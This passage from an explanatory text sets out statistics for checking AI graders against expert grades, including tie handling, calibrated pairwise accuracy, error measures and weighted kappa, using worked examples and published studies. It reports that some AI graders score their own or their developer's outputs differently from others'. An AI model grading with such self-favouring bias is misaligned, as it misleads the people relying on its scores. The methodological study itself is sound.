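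The chance that two randomly chosen answers get the same score is the sum of the squares of the scores' shares. An overseer that uses every point of a five-point rubric equally often ties 5 × 0.2², or 20 percent of pairs, which is the minimum for a large sample on that scale. An overseer that gives a 4 to 60 percent of answers, a 5 to 30 percent and a 3 to 10 percent ties 46 percent of pairs. Compressing scores into part of the scale therefore produces more ties whenever the scale only allows whole numbers.

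A finer scale helps only if the overseer uses it. GEMBA, an automatic measure that prompts GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for a quality score, mostly returns one of a few values. In the 2022 WMT data, Deutsch and colleagues found that the GPT-4 version tied 47 to 70 percent of pairs of translations of the same text, depending on the languages. MaTESe tied 40 to 81 percent. COMET-22 and Metric-X, both trained to predict a decimal score, never tied more than 1.3 percent.

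Human graders tied many of the same pairs. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and its score was the sum of fixed penalties, typically one point for a minor error and five for a major one. They tied 53 percent of English–German pairs, 44 percent of English–Russian pairs and 42 percent of Chinese–English pairs. Most ties were between two translations with no errors, so ties should become more common as translation systems improve.

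Two answers with the same grade may still differ in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) uses student essays rated from 1 to 6 and notes that a true tie on such a scale looks the same as a difference too small for the scale to record. Averaging several experts' grades reveals some of those differences, but it also changes acc_eq. Suppose a second group of experts graded the eight proofs, and the new averages separated proof 1 from proof 2 and proof 7 from proof 8 without changing any other order. The lenient overseer would drop from 1.00 to 0.93 and the compressed overseer from 0.64 to 0.57, because an overseer who scores in whole points can't reproduce differences of a third of a point. Researchers who compare acc_eq across studies therefore need to know how many grades went into each reference grade.

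### When the correlation is undefined

Like Pearson and Spearman, tau-b is undefined if an overseer gives every answer the same score, because C, D and Tₑ are then all zero. This rarely happens in a long list of scores, but it is common when researchers compute a separate correlation for each task and then average them, because each task may have only about fifteen answers. Researchers usually leave out the tasks with undefined results.

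Leaving out tasks where tau-b is undefined can reward an overseer for not distinguishing between answers on difficult tasks. Suppose an overseer's tau-b is 0.9 on an easy task and 0.1 on a hard one, for an average of 0.5. If it gave every answer to the hard task the same score, tau-b would be undefined for that task, and the average would rise to 0.9.

Deutsch and colleagues showed that coarser scoring is enough to produce this effect. They divided Metric-X's decimal scores into a few equally wide bins and replaced each score with its bin number. Translations of similar quality, which are the hardest to rank, often got the same number. This left fewer source texts with a defined correlation, and the average tau-b over those texts rose by a large margin.

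The same problem had affected the comparison of measures in the 2022 data. MaTESe had a higher average tau-b than Metric-X for English–German, 0.281 against 0.270. But MaTESe could be tested on only 773 source texts, and Metric-X on 1,133. On those 773 texts, Metric-X averaged 0.296.

Replacing an undefined correlation with zero would remove the incentive, but it would penalize an overseer who ties every answer to a task when the experts do the same. Acc_eq is always defined because its denominator is the number of pairs. An overseer who ties everything gets credit for exactly the pairs that the experts tied.

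### Tie calibration

Acc_eq has the opposite problem with overseers who never tie. Human graders tied 53 percent of the English–German pairs, but Metric-X gave different scores in over 99 percent of all the pairs, so it couldn't get much more than 47 percent right however well it ranked the rest. Its acc_eq was 0.325. An entry that gave every translation the same score got 0.534 and came fourth of 18.

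To correct for this, Deutsch and colleagues treat two scores as tied when the gap between them is no larger than a threshold, ε. Tie calibration is the search for the best threshold:

1. List every pair of answers with the gap between the overseer's two scores.
2. Set ε to zero, so that only identical scores are tied, and compute acc_eq.
3. Raise ε to the next larger gap on the list. All pairs with gaps up to ε now count as tied by the overseer, which is right if the experts tied them and wrong otherwise. Compute acc_eq again.
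4. Continue until every pair is tied, and keep the ε that gave the highest acc_eq.

In the example with six translations, the second measure's scores run from 0 to 5. With ε at zero, it is correct on 9 of 15 pairs. Raising ε to 1 ties five neighboring pairs. The human graders also tied three of these, so the measure gains three correct pairs and loses two, for a total of 10. The total stays at 10 for ε = 2, then falls to 9, 7 and 6 for ε = 3, 4 and 5. Calibration therefore raises the measure's acc_eq from 0.60 to 0.67, still far below the first measure's 0.93. For the eight proofs, the best threshold is zero for all three overseers, so calibration doesn't change their results.

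Researchers choose one ε for the whole dataset even when they compare only answers to the same task. Checking every gap is slow for large tables, but in their tests a random tenth of the pairs gave almost the same ε.

The method assumes that a gap of a given size means the same thing everywhere on the overseer's scale. It also produces ties that don't fit into one ranking. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and an ε of 1, the first two answers are tied and so are the last two, but the first and third are not.

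The choice of statistic substantially changed the ranking of the 18 entries. The table gives results for English–German, averaged over source texts, with each entry's rank in brackets.

| | tau-b | 2010 variant | Calibrated acc_eq |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 0.573 (6) |
| MaTESe | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 0.582 (4) |
| Metric-X | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.605 (1) |
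| Same score for everything | 0.000 (17) | −1.000 (18) | 0.534 (18) |

GEMBA-GPT-4 ranked first under tau-b, fifteenth under the 2010 variant, and sixth under calibrated acc_eq. It came first under tau-b partly because the averages left out tasks with undefined results. The 2010 variant counts GEMBA-GPT-4's many ties as reversals.

The last row is needed to interpret the others. Calibration can always raise ε until every pair is tied, so no overseer can score below the share of pairs that the experts tied. In this dataset that share is 0.534, and the best measure is only 7 points above it. For the eight proofs, giving every proof the same score would produce an acc_eq of 2/28, or 0.07. An acc_eq of 0.60 is therefore weak evidence of skill in this dataset but much stronger evidence for the eight proofs, so the share of expert ties is worth reporting next to it.

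The best threshold also depends on the dataset. For BLEURT-20, another measure with decimal scores, Deutsch and colleagues compared thresholds chosen on the 2021 and 2022 WMT data. The English–German thresholds were similar, and using one year's threshold on the other year's data changed acc_eq by about 2 percent. The Chinese–English threshold didn't transfer between years. They suspect this is because human graders tied 23 percent of the pairs in 2021 and 41 percent in 2022. When human ties are rare, there is little reason to tie translations. They therefore recommend choosing the threshold on the data used to test the measures, and argue that this is fair because every measure gets the same treatment.

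### Objections to calibration

The same treatment can still favor some overseers, because calibration can add ties to an overseer's scores but can't remove them. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, tested whether this matters by adding tiny random noise to the scores of MaTESe and GEMBA-MQM, a version of GEMBA that scores translations by their errors. The noise was too small to reverse the order of any two different scores, so it only put tied translations in a random order. A fair test should rank the noisy version no higher than the original.

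The researchers then removed tied or untied pairs from the 2023 data to vary the share of human ties. When there were few human ties, the noisy versions did significantly better than the originals. With no human ties, noisy GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second and the original second to last. The best threshold for the original measures stayed at zero until human graders had tied 39 percent of the pairs, while the thresholds for decimal scores kept changing. This range of conditions is realistic because the share of human ties in WMT test sets has varied from about 15 to 53 percent.

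If noise broke all twelve of the compressed overseer's ties at random, the overseer would lose the two that match the experts' ties and gain, on average, half of the other ten. It would then have 21 of 28 pairs right instead of 18, raising its acc_eq from 0.64 to 0.75, the same as the one-blunder overseer's. In general, breaking a tie at random gains half a pair on average if the experts separated the two answers and loses a whole pair if they tied them. Random tie-breaking therefore raises acc_eq on average whenever precision on ties, the share of the overseer's ties that the experts also tied, is below one third. This means acc_eq can be gamed in nearly the same way as the 2010 variant, at least when experts rarely tie answers.

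Choosing the threshold on separate data only partly solves the problem. Perrella and colleagues set aside a fifth of the translations for calibration and found that decimal scores were at a disadvantage if the share of human ties there differed much from the share in the test data. They still prefer separate data because it at least prevents a measure from being fitted to the exact distribution of ties it will be tested on. They suggest it might be better to study what a given score difference means for each measure and fix its threshold in advance.

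### Objections to counting pairs equally

Acc_eq and all versions of tau also do not account for how far apart the two answers in a pair are. The ten pairs that the compressed overseer scores as tied are all only one or two points apart on the expert scale, while the six pairs that the one-blunder overseer reverses are 3.3 points apart on average. Acc_eq is higher for the one-blunder overseer because it gets fewer pairs wrong, even though its mistakes are larger.

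One of the inventors of acc_eq later made this criticism in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025). The paper found that a model given only the translation, and not the source text, ranked sixth of 26 measures under calibrated acc_eq in the 2024 English–German data. Such a model can judge whether a translation reads well but not whether it is accurate. The paper also treated two repeat sets of human scores for the 2023 translations as if they were automatic measures, and these ranked only fifth and eighth.

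That last result has two possible explanations. The best automatic measures may agree with the first human graders more closely than other qualified humans do, or the statistic may give too much weight to small differences. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, a 2025 paper that adds human graders to the rankings from several years of WMT, examines the first explanation. Dilanni and Deutsch assume that people are the better judges and conclude that the second is correct.

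Their alternative, Pairwise Difference Pearson, still compares pairs of answers but doesn't weight them equally. For each pair of answers to the same task, it takes the difference between the overseer's scores and the difference between the experts' grades, then computes one Pearson correlation between these differences over all pairs. With only one task, it equals the ordinary Pearson correlation, so the compressed overseer would again lead, 0.90 to 0.49. Under this statistic, the model that sees only the translation fell to sixteenth place, and the two human entries came first and second.

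To find out why, the researchers built an artificial measure for each type of translation error that detected every error of that type and no others. The measures' results under acc_eq correlated more strongly with how common the error type was (Spearman correlation of 0.66) than with how heavily human graders penalized it (0.30). For the new statistic, the correlations were 0.40 with frequency and 0.74 with the penalty. However, the new statistic is a Pearson correlation, so a single extreme score affects it more than acc_eq.

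Brocai and Becker make a related argument about AI models that compare two texts. They assume that a grader prefers text A to text B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference in quality. A wrong verdict is strong evidence of a fault in the grader when the gap is large, but weak evidence when the gap is near zero, because even a good grader's verdict is then close to a coin flip. They simulated overseers who all agreed with the human verdict on exactly 60 percent of pairs but made their mistakes on different pairs. The final ranking matched the true one less well when more of an overseer's mistakes fell on pairs with large gaps.

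Their tests of six small models on two sets of 200 texts support the same conclusion. In one set, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict after the two texts swapped places on only 22 percent of pairs, while GPT-5.4-nano did so on 78 percent. Yet the two models' final rankings had similar Spearman correlations with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Across all twelve combinations of model and text set, the quality of the ranking was closely related to consistency on widely separated pairs but not clearly related to consistency on close pairs. With only twelve data points, a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers recommend reporting agreement separately for close and distant pairs, and note that close pairs matter more when the answers are all of similar quality.

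### What WMT and other evaluations use now

WMT has kept acc_eq despite these objections. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) used the calibrated version for single translations and compared only translations of the same source text. For the average scores of whole translation systems, it used soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for statistical uncertainty.

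General-purpose AI models did poorly at scoring single translations in 2025. Across 14 language pairs, GPT-4.1 averaged an acc_eq of 0.489 and Claude 4 averaged 0.352, while YiSi-1, an older measure that compares a translation with a human-written one, led with 0.558. Both AI models were among the best when scores were averaged for each translation system. Lavie and colleagues call for more analysis and note that the texts were longer, harder and fewer than in earlier years.

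Ties may also have contributed. Most human scores came from a 0-to-100 slider, which produces fewer ties than counting errors. A test model that had only the source text, and so had to give every translation of a source the same score, got 0.193, which implies that human graders tied only about a fifth of the pairs. An AI model that gives many translations the same round number would therefore get most of its tied pairs wrong, and calibration couldn't fix this. Publishing each model's share of ties would show whether this happened.

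According to the task overview from WMT (2026), the 2026 ranking will be based on correlation with human scores for both single translations and systems, but the overview does not specify which correlation. WMT also adds a task in which automatic systems only have to decide whether a translation is free of errors. That task uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which equals Pearson, Spearman and tau-b for two columns of yes-or-no answers.

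Researchers who test AI overseers on other kinds of work use similar statistics. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports tau-b and Spearman, but its main statistic is a pairwise accuracy that counts a tie as correct only if the experts also tied the two texts. The paper computes this accuracy for each task and averages the results, without calibrating ties. On 640 research reports, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a scoring rubric agreed with the experts on 57 percent of pairs, while GPT-4o-mini with reference material agreed on only 24 percent. The lower figure could mean that GPT-4o-mini often reversed the experts' order or that it gave many reports the same score. Counts of discordant and tied pairs would distinguish these two faults.

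## Mean absolute error and signed bias

An overseer can have a perfect correlation with the experts and still give every answer the wrong grade. Error statistics catch this because they start from the gap between the two scores for each answer:

error = overseer's score − reference grade

A positive error means that the overseer was too generous. Four statistics summarize the errors on n answers:

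signed bias = sum of the errors / n

mean absolute error (MAE) = sum of the errors without their signs / n

root mean squared error (RMSE) = √(sum of the squared errors / n)

within-one-point agreement = share of answers with an error from −1 to +1

| | Lenient | Compressed | One-blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on proofs 1 to 8 | +1 on every proof | +2, +2, +1, 0, 0, −1, −2, −2 | 0 on seven proofs, −6 on the last |
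| Signed bias | +1.00 | 0.00 | −0.75 |
| MAE | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| RMSE | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| Within one point | 100% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Pearson | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

The one-blunder overseer has the smallest MAE despite having the worst correlation. The compressed overseer's signed bias is zero, but it has the largest MAE. The lenient overseer never gives the expert's grade, yet its within-one-point agreement is 100% because every score is within one point of that grade.

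### Errors in one direction

The size of the signed bias never exceeds the MAE, and the two are equal only when all the errors are in the same direction. Over-marking contributes (MAE + bias) / 2 to the MAE, and under-marking contributes (MAE − bias) / 2. For the compressed overseer, each contributes 0.625 points per proof.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) has examples of both extremes, from exams marked on a scale of 0 to 27. On the 9th-grade exam, the largest bias of any AI model was only −0.36 points, but even the most accurate model had an MAE of 2.66, so over-marking and under-marking nearly canceled out. On the 12th-grade exam, GPT-4.1 had a bias of +4.68. No model's MAE exceeded 4.97 on either exam, so almost all of GPT-4.1's error must have been over-marking. Its bias was a third of the average human mark of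 14, although the paper describes the biases as relatively small.

Errors in one direction are easier to correct, because shifting every score by a constant removes the bias. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two automatic judges on essays, and 91 and 88 percent of their wrong scores were too low. In the same paper, judges had done far worse than a reference based on human raters on 12 scoring criteria, but the best constant shift left them at most 1.1 points below it.

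Opposite biases on different systems can cancel out, leaving an overall bias near zero. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts grade 435 AI-written proofs from 0 to 7. OpenAI's o3, given a reference solution and a marking scheme, had a bias of −0.008 and an MAE of 0.96. But it under-marked its own proofs by 0.37 points on average and over-marked Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 0.31. Anyone using its scores to compare the two systems would have misjudged the gap between them by about 0.7 points. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, all six models tested over-marked the proofs by 0.92 to 2.61 points.

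### Rare large errors

MAE gives one error of six points the same weight as six errors of one point. RMSE squares the errors first, so the single large error contributes 36 and the six small ones contribute 6 in total. This is why the overseer with one large error has the smallest MAE but the largest RMSE.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models as graders of 224 answers by high-school students to mathematics exam questions. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's score exactly on 37.7 percent of answers and GPT-5.2 on 33.9 percent, but GPT-5.2 made more large errors. It was off by three points or more on 21.4 percent of answers, compared with 12.6 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The mean squared error (MSE, the square of RMSE) was 5.28 for GPT-5.2 and 2.96 for Gemini 3 Pro. Judging by the published error rates, errors of three points or more made up about 80 percent of GPT-5.2's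 squared error and a little over half of its absolute error. When a second person graded 50 of the answers, no score differed from the expert's by more than one point.

The choice between absolute and squared error also affects how best to combine repeated scores. The mean of a set of numbers has the smallest total squared distance from them, and the median has the smallest total absolute distance. When Ma and colleagues ran o3 five times on each proof, the mean of the five scores gave the lowest RMSE (1.17, against 1.19 for the median), and the median gave the lowest MAE (0.93, against 0.94 for the mean).

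Those differences are tiny, but within-one-point agreement was 78 percent for the median and 70 percent for the mean. Fractional scores probably explain this. If the expert grade is 3 and the five scores are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the median of 4 is within one point of the expert grade, but the mean of 4.2 is not.

### What squared error is made of

MSE splits exactly into three parts: bias, a difference in spread, and imperfect correlation. The derivation takes three steps.

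1. The average square of any set of numbers is the square of their mean plus their variance. The mean of the errors is the signed bias, so MSE = bias² + variance of the errors.
2. The errors are differences between two columns, and the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. With SDₒ and SDₑ for the standard deviations of the overseer's and the experts' scores, the variance of the errors = SDₒ² + SDₑ² − 2 × covariance.
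3. The covariance is r × SDₒ × SDₑ. Substituting this and rearranging gives

MSE = bias² + (SDₒ − SDₑ)² + 2 × SDₒ × SDₑ × (1 − r)

The variances must use n, not n − 1, for the parts to add up.

| | Squared bias | Difference in spread | Imperfect correlation | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Compressed | 0.00 | 2.06 | 0.19 | 2.25 |
| One-blunder | 0.56 | 0.00 | 3.94 | 4.50 |

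Each overseer's main fault appears in a different column, and correlation is sensitive only to the third part.

MSE can therefore improve while correlation does not. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, use this split to explain a common pattern in training models that predict numbers: correlation with the correct values stops rising early, while MSE keeps falling because the model is still matching the mean and spread of those values. A fall in an overseer's MSE doesn't necessarily mean that the overseer has become better at telling good answers from bad ones.

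The split also helps in comparing overseers that differ in severity. Ospanov and colleagues report RMSE and bias for models grading 48 olympiad proofs with a reference solution and marking scheme. Subtracting the squared bias from MSE and taking the square root gives the RMSE that would remain if each model's average error were removed:

| | RMSE | Signed bias | RMSE without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
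| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.28 | −0.69 | 2.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.50 | +1.35 | 2.10 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 3.29 | +2.24 | 2.41 |

Most of the gap between Kimi-K2.5 and the other two comes from leniency. Ospanov and colleagues' grading method, in which a model argues for each possible grade and then repeatedly judges those arguments, cut Kimi-K2.5's bias to 0.20, but its RMSE was still 2.65. Subtracting the original bias from Kimi-K2.5's original scores would give a lower RMSE of 2.41. This comparison slightly favors subtraction, because the bias was estimated from the same 48 proofs.

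An overseer can also lower its squared error by compressing its scores toward their mean. For a given positive correlation r, MSE is lowest when the overseer has no bias and its standard deviation is r times the experts'. Suppose r is 0.5 and the overseer has no bias. If its scores are as spread out as the experts', its MSE equals the variance of the expert grades, which is no better than giving every answer the average expert grade. If it halves its spread around the same mean, its MSE falls by a quarter, although it ranks the answers as before. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compares the standard deviations of model and human scores to detect this compression.

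### Constant scores as a baseline

An MAE of 1.5 on a seven-point scale may be good or useless, depending on how much the expert grades vary. Suppose experts give eight of ten answers a 0 and the other two a 7. An overseer that gives every answer a 0 is wrong by 7 points twice, for an MAE of 1.4. Another overseer gives the two good answers a 7 and the eight bad ones a 2. It separates good from bad perfectly and has a correlation of 1.00 with the expert grades, but its MAE is 1.6.

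The natural baseline is the best constant score, which is the median expert grade for MAE and the mean for MSE. For the eight proofs, the median and mean are both 3.5, giving an MAE of 1.75 and an MSE of 3.75. All three overseers have a lower MAE than the baseline, but the one-blunder overseer has a higher MSE, at 4.50.

The lowest achievable MAE isn't always zero either. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* limits graders in one test to four of the eight possible grades, so even the best possible grader has an MAE of 3.9 percent. Noise in expert grades can also keep the minimum above zero.

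*RefGrader* shows that a model's grades can correlate fairly well with expert grades and still have larger errors than the baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each problem and proof once and gave a grade from 0 to 7, without a reference solution. One set of proofs came from MathArena, a site that publishes expert-graded AI solutions to recent competitions. The other set had 90 AI solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist.

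| | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Spearman | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| MAE | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Mean absolute deviation of the expert grades | 1.87 | 1.68 |
| RMSE | 2.75 | 2.21 |
| Standard deviation of the expert grades | 2.42 | 2.22 |
| Within one point | 32% | 50% |
| Within one point, always giving the commonest grade | 56% | 31% |

An overseer who gives every proof the average expert grade has an MAE equal to the grades' mean absolute deviation and an RMSE equal to their standard deviation. The model did worse than this baseline by both measures on MathArena, and about as well on the shortlist problems. Its main fault was scoring weak proofs too high, as it almost never gave fewer than 3 points.

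Much of this error can be corrected in principle. The best straight-line adjustment of an overseer's scores reduces RMSE to SDₑ × √(1 − r²), which is about 1.81 for MathArena. Averaging repeated grades from the same model did not consistently improve the results, as expected when errors are mostly systematic.

The baselines depend on how the researchers prepared the data. They removed many of the zeros from the MathArena sample to balance it. Always answering 0 would have been a stronger baseline if they had kept all the zeros. Experts gave each shortlist proof one of four grades, which the researchers converted to 1, 3, 5 and 7. A score of 2, 4 or 6 is then within one point of two grades, which makes it easier to land within one point of the expert's grade.

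*RefGrader* also tested ways to improve the grading. On MathArena, showing the model a similar reference solution raised Pearson from 0.66 to 0.71 but lowered MAE only from 2.32 to 2.27. Having the model also analyze that solution and write a rubric for the problem raised Pearson only to 0.73 but lowered MAE to 1.49. The rubric seems to have helped mainly with deciding how many points to give, and much less with telling which proofs were better. The best version reached an MAE of 1.26.

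### Small errors on essays that nobody could rank

In their physics marking study, Yeadon and colleagues warn that a marker can have a low MAE and still fail to distinguish good work from poor. They averaged the marks of five AI models, which they call a committee. The table shows the committee's MAE as a share of the available marks, next to its Spearman correlation with the human marks.

| Task | Help given to the models | MAE / available marks | Spearman |
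|---|---|---|---|
| University exam questions | None | 0.216 | 0.70 |
| School and textbook questions | None | 0.127 | 0.85 |
| School and textbook questions | Correct solution | 0.083 | 0.89 |
| School and textbook questions | False solution | 0.316 | 0.77 |
| Essays | None | 0.134 | 0.09 |
| Essays | Guidance and marked examples | 0.032 | 0.03 |

Giving the committee marked examples cut its MAE on essays from 13.4 to 3.2 marks out of 100. This is the lowest error in the table and less than half the average difference of 6.8 marks between two human markers. But the same setup produced the worst ranking in the table, and the examples pulled the AI marks closer together, to a standard deviation of 4.3, compared with 6.1 for the human marks.

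Giving every essay the same mark would probably have done even better. The reference grade was the average of five human marks, and the human markers barely agreed on which essays were better (their average pairwise Spearman correlation was 0.05). Averaging five nearly unrelated marks, each with a standard deviation of 6.1, gives a standard deviation of about 3. If those averages follow a bell curve, giving every essay the overall mean would produce an MAE of about 2.4 marks, below the committee's 3.2.

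The false solutions had the opposite effect. When the models received a deliberately altered answer to each school or textbook question, they often marked correct work as wrong because it didn't match. The MAE rose to two and a half times its level without a solution, but the Spearman correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.77.

### Agreement as one minus the error

Some agreement rates are absolute errors in another form. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, had AI models do work tasks from 44 occupations. Graders compared each result with a human professional's. A comparison scores 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores H and A,

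agreement = average of 1 − |H − A|

The agreement rate is one minus the mean absolute error (MAE). Opposite verdicts count as 0, and a tie against a clear preference counts as 0.5. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with human experts 65.7 percent of the time by this measure, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8 percent of the time. These figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the automated grader often couldn't grade them or was unlikely to grade them reliably.

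A grader who called every comparison a tie would get at least 50 percent agreement, so the 5-point gap is larger than it looks. The automated grader beat that baseline by at most three quarters as much as the experts did. Always choosing the professional does even better on weak models. If experts prefer the professional's work in 85 percent of comparisons and never call a tie, this strategy gives 85 percent agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues found that both agreement rates were highest for less capable models, which they attribute to those models' work being easier to tell from a professional's. A high rate on such models is therefore weak evidence of a good grader.

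The automated grader agreed less with experts when scoring the work of capable OpenAI models. The researchers connect this with evidence that models often favor their own output. The agreement rate can't confirm that explanation, because taking the absolute difference removes the direction of the error. The signed bias for each model would show whether the grader scored OpenAI's models higher than the experts did.

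## Weighted kappa

Like MAE, an agreement rate needs a baseline, and Cohen's kappa has one built in. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 for two graders who sort items into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of answers that get the same grade from both graders. Chance agreement is the share that would match if each grader kept the same mix of grades but assigned them at random. It equals the sum, over all grades, of the expert's share of answers with that grade multiplied by the overseer's share. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

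The compressed overseer matches the experts on proofs 4 and 5, so its observed agreement is 2/8, or 0.25. It gave half the proofs a 3 and the other half a 4, while the experts gave each of those grades to one proof in eight. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.125, or 0.125, and kappa is (0.25 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125), or 0.14. The one-blunder overseer gets 0.85. The lenient overseer gets −0.12 because it never gives the expert's grade. Plain kappa treats grades as unordered categories, so a score one point too high counts the same as a score six points too low.

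### Linear and quadratic weights

In 1968 Cohen published a weighted version, in which some disagreements cost more than others:

weighted kappa = 1 − average cost of the actual disagreements / average cost expected by chance

The expected penalty is the average penalty over every pairing of an expert grade with an overseer score, which is 64 pairs for the eight proofs. With linear weights, the penalty is the gap between the two scores, so the average actual penalty is the MAE. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the gap, so the average actual penalty is the MSE. If every disagreement has the same penalty, the formula gives plain kappa.

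| | Lenient | Compressed | One-blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain kappa | −0.12 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| MAE | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Average gap expected by chance | 2.38 | 1.75 | 2.31 |
| Linear kappa | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| MSE | 1.00 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| Average squared gap expected by chance | 8.50 | 4.00 | 8.25 |
| Quadratic kappa (QWK) | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The three versions rank the overseers in three different orders. Plain and linear kappa both rank the one-blunder overseer first, because seven of its eight scores are exactly right. QWK ranks the lenient overseer first by a wide margin and puts the one-blunder overseer only slightly above the compressed one.

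All of these weights set the penalty for a disagreement to the gap between the grades raised to some power. *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter* (Van Oest, 2023) works out how the coefficient changes with that power. On a five-grade scale, linear weights give a miss of one grade 75 percent of the credit for an exact match, and quadratic weights give it 94 percent. A miss of three grades gets 25 percent with linear weights and 44 percent with quadratic weights.

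Quadratic weights usually produce the higher coefficient, as they did in 19 of the 20 published tables in a comparison Van Oest cites. The coefficient tends to rise with the power when large gaps are rarer, relative to chance, than small ones. The one-blunder overseer has the opposite pattern, so its kappa falls as the power rises. Its only error is a six-point gap, which occurs in one proof out of eight, although chance predicts one in 32.

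Van Oest advises researchers to choose the weights before collecting data and warns that some may pick quadratic weights to make agreement look high. Quadratic weights make sense if only major disagreements matter. Linear weights are the natural choice unless there is a clear reason to use others.

Linear kappa can also be interpreted as a weighted average of plain kappas, one for each pass mark that could split the scale into pass and fail. A pass mark has more weight if chance disagreement there is larger. *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012) credits this interpretation to Vanbelle and Albert. At a pass mark of 4, the compressed overseer agrees with the experts on every proof, so its kappa is 1.00. At a pass mark of 2, 3, 5 or 6, it either passes all eight proofs or fails all eight, so its kappa is zero. The pass mark of 4 has a weight of 0.5 out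 of a total of 1.75, which gives the 0.29 in the table.

### Lin's concordance coefficient

QWK has an equivalent formula that shows how it treats an offset and compression. The derivation takes three steps.

1. As in the split of squared error, MSE = (difference in means)² + variance of x + variance of y − 2 × covariance.
2. Pairing scores at random makes the covariance zero and leaves the means and variances unchanged. The squared gap expected by chance is therefore (difference in means)² + variance of x + variance of y.
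3. QWK is one minus the first quantity divided by the second. Everything cancels from the numerator except the covariance:

QWK = 2 × covariance / [variance of x + variance of y + (difference in means)²]

The variances again use n, not n − 1. The statistician Lawrence Lin proposed the same formula in 1989 as a concordance coefficient for continuous measurements, so it also works for overseers who give decimal scores. (QWK has a close link to the intraclass correlation too, the subject of the next section.)

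Since the covariance is r times the two standard deviations, QWK is Pearson's r multiplied by a penalty:

penalty = 2 × SDₒ × SDₑ / [SDₒ² + SDₑ² + (difference in means)²]

| | Pearson's r | Penalty | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Compressed | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| One-blunder | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.45 |

The penalty equals 1 only when the two means and the two standard deviations match, so a positive QWK cannot exceed r. The compressed and one-blunder overseers have almost the same QWK for different reasons. Stretching the compressed overseer's scores to the experts' mean and spread would raise its QWK to 0.90, but this kind of adjustment would not help the one-blunder overseer much.

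Mild faults lower QWK only a little. If the graders' spreads match, an offset of half a standard deviation gives a penalty factor of 0.89, and an offset of one standard deviation gives 0.67. If the means match, an overseer with half the experts' spread gets 0.80, and one with a quarter gets 0.47. An overseer with twice the experts' spread also gets 0.80, because the formula treats the two graders alike. You therefore can't tell from QWK alone whether an overseer's scores are too cautious or too extreme. Warrens notes an older complaint by Graham and Jackson that QWK tends to behave like a measure of association rather than agreement.

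### Pass or fail

On a two-grade scale the only possible gap is one grade, so plain, linear and quadratic kappa are equal. The correlations also become a single number, as Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, explain. Let a be the number of answers that both graders pass, d the number that both fail, b the number that only the overseer passes and c the number that only the expert passes. Then Pearson, Spearman, tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) all equal

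phi = (a × d − b × c) / √[(a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d)]

Spearman equals Pearson because replacing two values with their ranks only changes the labels for pass and fail. Tau-b has the same numerator, a × d − b × c, because each of the a × d concordant pairs combines an answer that both graders pass with one that both fail, and there are b × c discordant pairs. When a paper reports several of these five statistics for pass-or-fail verdicts, together they provide only one piece of evidence.

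Kappa has the same numerator, doubled, and a different denominator:

kappa = 2 × (a × d − b × c) / [(a + c) × (c + d) + (a + b) × (b + d)]

Weighted kappa equals phi when the overseer and the experts pass the same share of answers, and is closer to zero than phi otherwise. The first two rows of this table are Rao and Callison-Burch's examples. The third is an invented example in which the overseer passes 90 of 100 answers and the experts pass 50.

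| Pass rate, experts / overseer | a | b | c | d | Accuracy | Phi | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 60% | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.408 | 0.400 |
| 10% / 5% | 5 | 0 | 5 | 90 | 0.95 | 0.688 | 0.643 |
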